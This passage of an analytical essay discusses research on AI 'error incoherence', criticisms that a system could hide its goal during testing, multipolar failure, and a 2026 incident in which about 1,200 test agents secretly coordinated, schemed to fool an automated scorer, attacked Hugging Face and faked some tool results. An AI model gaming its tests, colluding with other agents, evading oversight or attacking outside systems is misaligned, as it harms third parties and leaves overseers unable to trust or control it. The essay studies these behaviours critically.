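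The last row of the table shows the effect of averaging. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Operators could remove much of the error due to variance this way when a system only has to give an answer. This is harder when the system acts, because a department that has sent out six different orders can't average them.

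### Consistent by whose standard?

Bias in these experiments means distance from the answer people intended. A model's answers can be scattered and far from that answer while the model is entirely consistent about a goal of its own.

A thief might break into a different house every night. If we record only which house he enters, his behaviour is nearly all variance, and we might conclude that he has no stable aim. Recording whether he steals something would show no variance. A good poker player also has to vary how she plays similar hands, because opponents would exploit a fixed habit. A commenter on Hägele and colleagues' work objected that their measure would treat such skilful randomness as incoherence.

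The measure also compares separate attempts, but harm happens within one attempt. A purchasing system might pick a supplier at random each January, then spend the year steering every order to it and hiding the defects. Its choices would vary a great deal across 30 simulated years, even though within any one year it would pursue a single goal as consistently as the paperclip machine.

The main published criticism is a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. Several of the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. The critic imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. It would score close to 100% for error-incoherence and hardly ever be wrong, and the critic asks why anyone should find that reassuring. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score zero. The critic also argues that a small model's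 bias may come from lack of ability, as it probably did in the imitation experiment, so it tells us little about models that can do what people want but have some other aim.

The critic's strongest point is that a system could hide its goal during testing. It would then give the intended answers apart from occasional slips. Because those slips would be mostly variance, the system would look incoherent but harmless until it stopped hiding its goal.

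One of the researchers agreed with some of this and said that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. They suggested something like "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the team had measured. The team hadn't studied whether a model's errors are consistent within a single attempt, which is what matters with the purchasing system and its favourite supplier. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and warn that the method can't measure much about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The critic also made corrections after a commenter, David Johnston, showed that the critic's post had exaggerated how often larger models were more coherent.

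Johnston also gave the best defence of the research. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should usually be consistent. If capable models mostly fail inconsistently, that is some evidence against this view. Johnston would describe it as "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems right. The finding about long tasks is solid for the models of 2025, and it is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust one attempt at a long job. It is much weaker evidence about whether a later system will have a harmful goal.

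Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the distance between a model's behaviour and the objective that training rewarded, and the distance between that objective and the one people had in mind. As models improve, variance and the first distance should both shrink. They concede that if the training objective was badly chosen, the second distance would then make up most of the remaining error. An incoherent model might therefore, as it becomes more capable, come to reliably pursue an objective that people didn't intend.

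### Where the risk can go

The most obvious place for the risk to move is a consistent pattern of behaviour that the declaration hides, as with the department that always buys from Corvo. A good charter can make this worse if talk replaces action, as in Brunsson's account.

If an AI system's behaviour really is inconsistent, the danger is accidents, which can kill people without anyone intending harm. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. A system that takes 100,000 actions a day and makes a serious random mistake in one of every 10,000 will make about ten such mistakes a day.

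Still, accidents are easier to manage than a hidden plan. Random mistakes don't conceal one another, and a system that makes them has no reason to disable the alarms that detect them. Engineers have long built industrial plants that survive their operators' mistakes. Replacing an AI that coherently pursues a hostile goal with one that makes random mistakes lowers the risk, provided that the mistakes are small enough to recover from and don't all happen at once.

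A gap between words and deeds can also harm people who rely on what a system declares. Suppose that 2% of Corvo's parts are faulty, and a hospital buys 1,000 of them through the department. If the department has no safety charter, the hospital tests half of the parts, finds about 10 of the 20 faulty ones, and installs the other 10. If the hospital trusts a charter and tests only one part in twenty, it installs about 19 faulty parts. The department behaves the same way in both cases, but trusting the charter nearly doubles the number of faulty parts installed. An operator who removes a check because an AI agent sounds committed to its rules takes the same kind of risk, since agents have broken their rules in runs that they began with equally strong commitments.

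Finally, many systems can together cause harm that none of them aims at. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, told such a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies hand their management over to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until people depend on them but can no longer follow what they are doing. Production keeps growing and gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it would continue in much the same direction if other agents replaced the ones taking part.

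Every company in the story could have an accurate charter and consistent conduct. An inspector who checked each one separately for a harmful goal or a gap between words and deeds would pass them all. Even if the owners had reliable AI systems and asked them for a warning, they would find it hard to agree on limits. Each owner loses money by slowing down alone, much as the coffee drinker goes short if he gives up his week's coffee and his partner doesn't return the favour.

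### Twelve hundred agents and a test they couldn't pass

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

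OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a target program by using one particular flaw. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many of the exercises were impossible because of an oversight in the test's design.

About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they began large joint projects to fool it, in which coordinators handed out assignments. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have submitted the data at the start and passed.

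The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and about 700 agents took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the inquiry, described the motive as stealing solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the scorer worked than for answers to steal. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report adds that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning. Other agents hoped to find solutions to their own exercises or gain access to more computers.

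In terms of the four cases, the agents' conduct didn't match the objective in their instructions, but it was far from random. "Get a passing score by any means" predicts most of what they did, including their interest in the scorer, while "show that you can exploit this flaw" predicts very little of it. This looks like the kind of bias that Hägele and colleagues worried would remain in capable systems, although the investigators didn't study how training had produced it.

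Error-incoherence would give conflicting answers about the incident, depending on which agents an observer counted. Score an agent 1 if it joined the attack and 0 if it stayed out, where 0 is the intended behaviour. If a share $p$ of the agents join, then

$$\text{Error} = p, \qquad \text{Bias}^2 = p^2, \qquad \text{Variance} = p(1-p),$$

so error-incoherence is $1-p$. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, only 3.5% of them joined the attack, and error-incoherence was 96.5%, which suggests a freak accident. But of the 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack got going, more than 90% joined. Among those, error-incoherence was below 10%, which suggests a strong and consistent tendency. (The agents had different exercises, so this is only a rough analogue of the published measure.) What looked like chance from a distance depended largely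 on whether an agent had found the others.

It is less clear whether the agents valued their own scores or the group's success. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by how the agents put collective efforts above individual goals. The magazine also describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail.

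Before we attribute a group goal to these agents, we should ask how much they gave up. Recruiting agents looked for others with little budget left and reminded some of them that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. An agent that expects to fail gives up almost nothing by helping, so it might help even if it cared much more about its own score. An agent that gave up a good chance of passing to help the group would be better evidence. Wijk and colleagues do report that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they joined partly from a general inclination to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this inclination.

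The group was also something of a hot mess. Its members duplicated work, quarrelled over shared equipment, and broke their own machines. One coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test, and agents searched them for a link without finding one. By the end of the period the investigators studied, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer and had learned little about it from the attack. None of this protected Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones, Cotra later wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

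The incident resembles Critch's story in one respect. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents had been leaving one another notes since May. In early July OpenAI took offline and rebuilt the system they were using, and within days new agents had set up another message board. The agent that started the main board later passed its work to a newcomer that had the same exercise and a much larger budget left, so the work could continue without the original agent.

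But about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. New agents may have rebuilt the board because they were nearly identical to the old ones, and a different model might have left it alone. Critch's process is supposed to continue regardless of who takes part, and we can't tell from this incident whether it would have. The attack also differs from a harm that none of the parts intended, because hundreds of agents were deliberately working on it once it was under way, even though nobody had assigned it.

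The investigators' conclusion about motive rests mostly on the agents' own messages and written reasoning. There was far too much of this for three people to read in six days, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some of the results that their tools appeared to return, though the fakes that the investigators found were small tests. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, but a faked record would still mislead anyone who trusted it.

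Knowing the motive would help predict what similar agents will do next. If the agents mainly wanted to pass, giving them exercises they can solve should remove most of their interest in other people's computers. If they mainly wanted to help their peers, an agent that had already finished its own exercise would still join an attack when the others asked. OpenAI could test this by putting an agent that has finished its exercise in a simulation with a message board full of requests for help.
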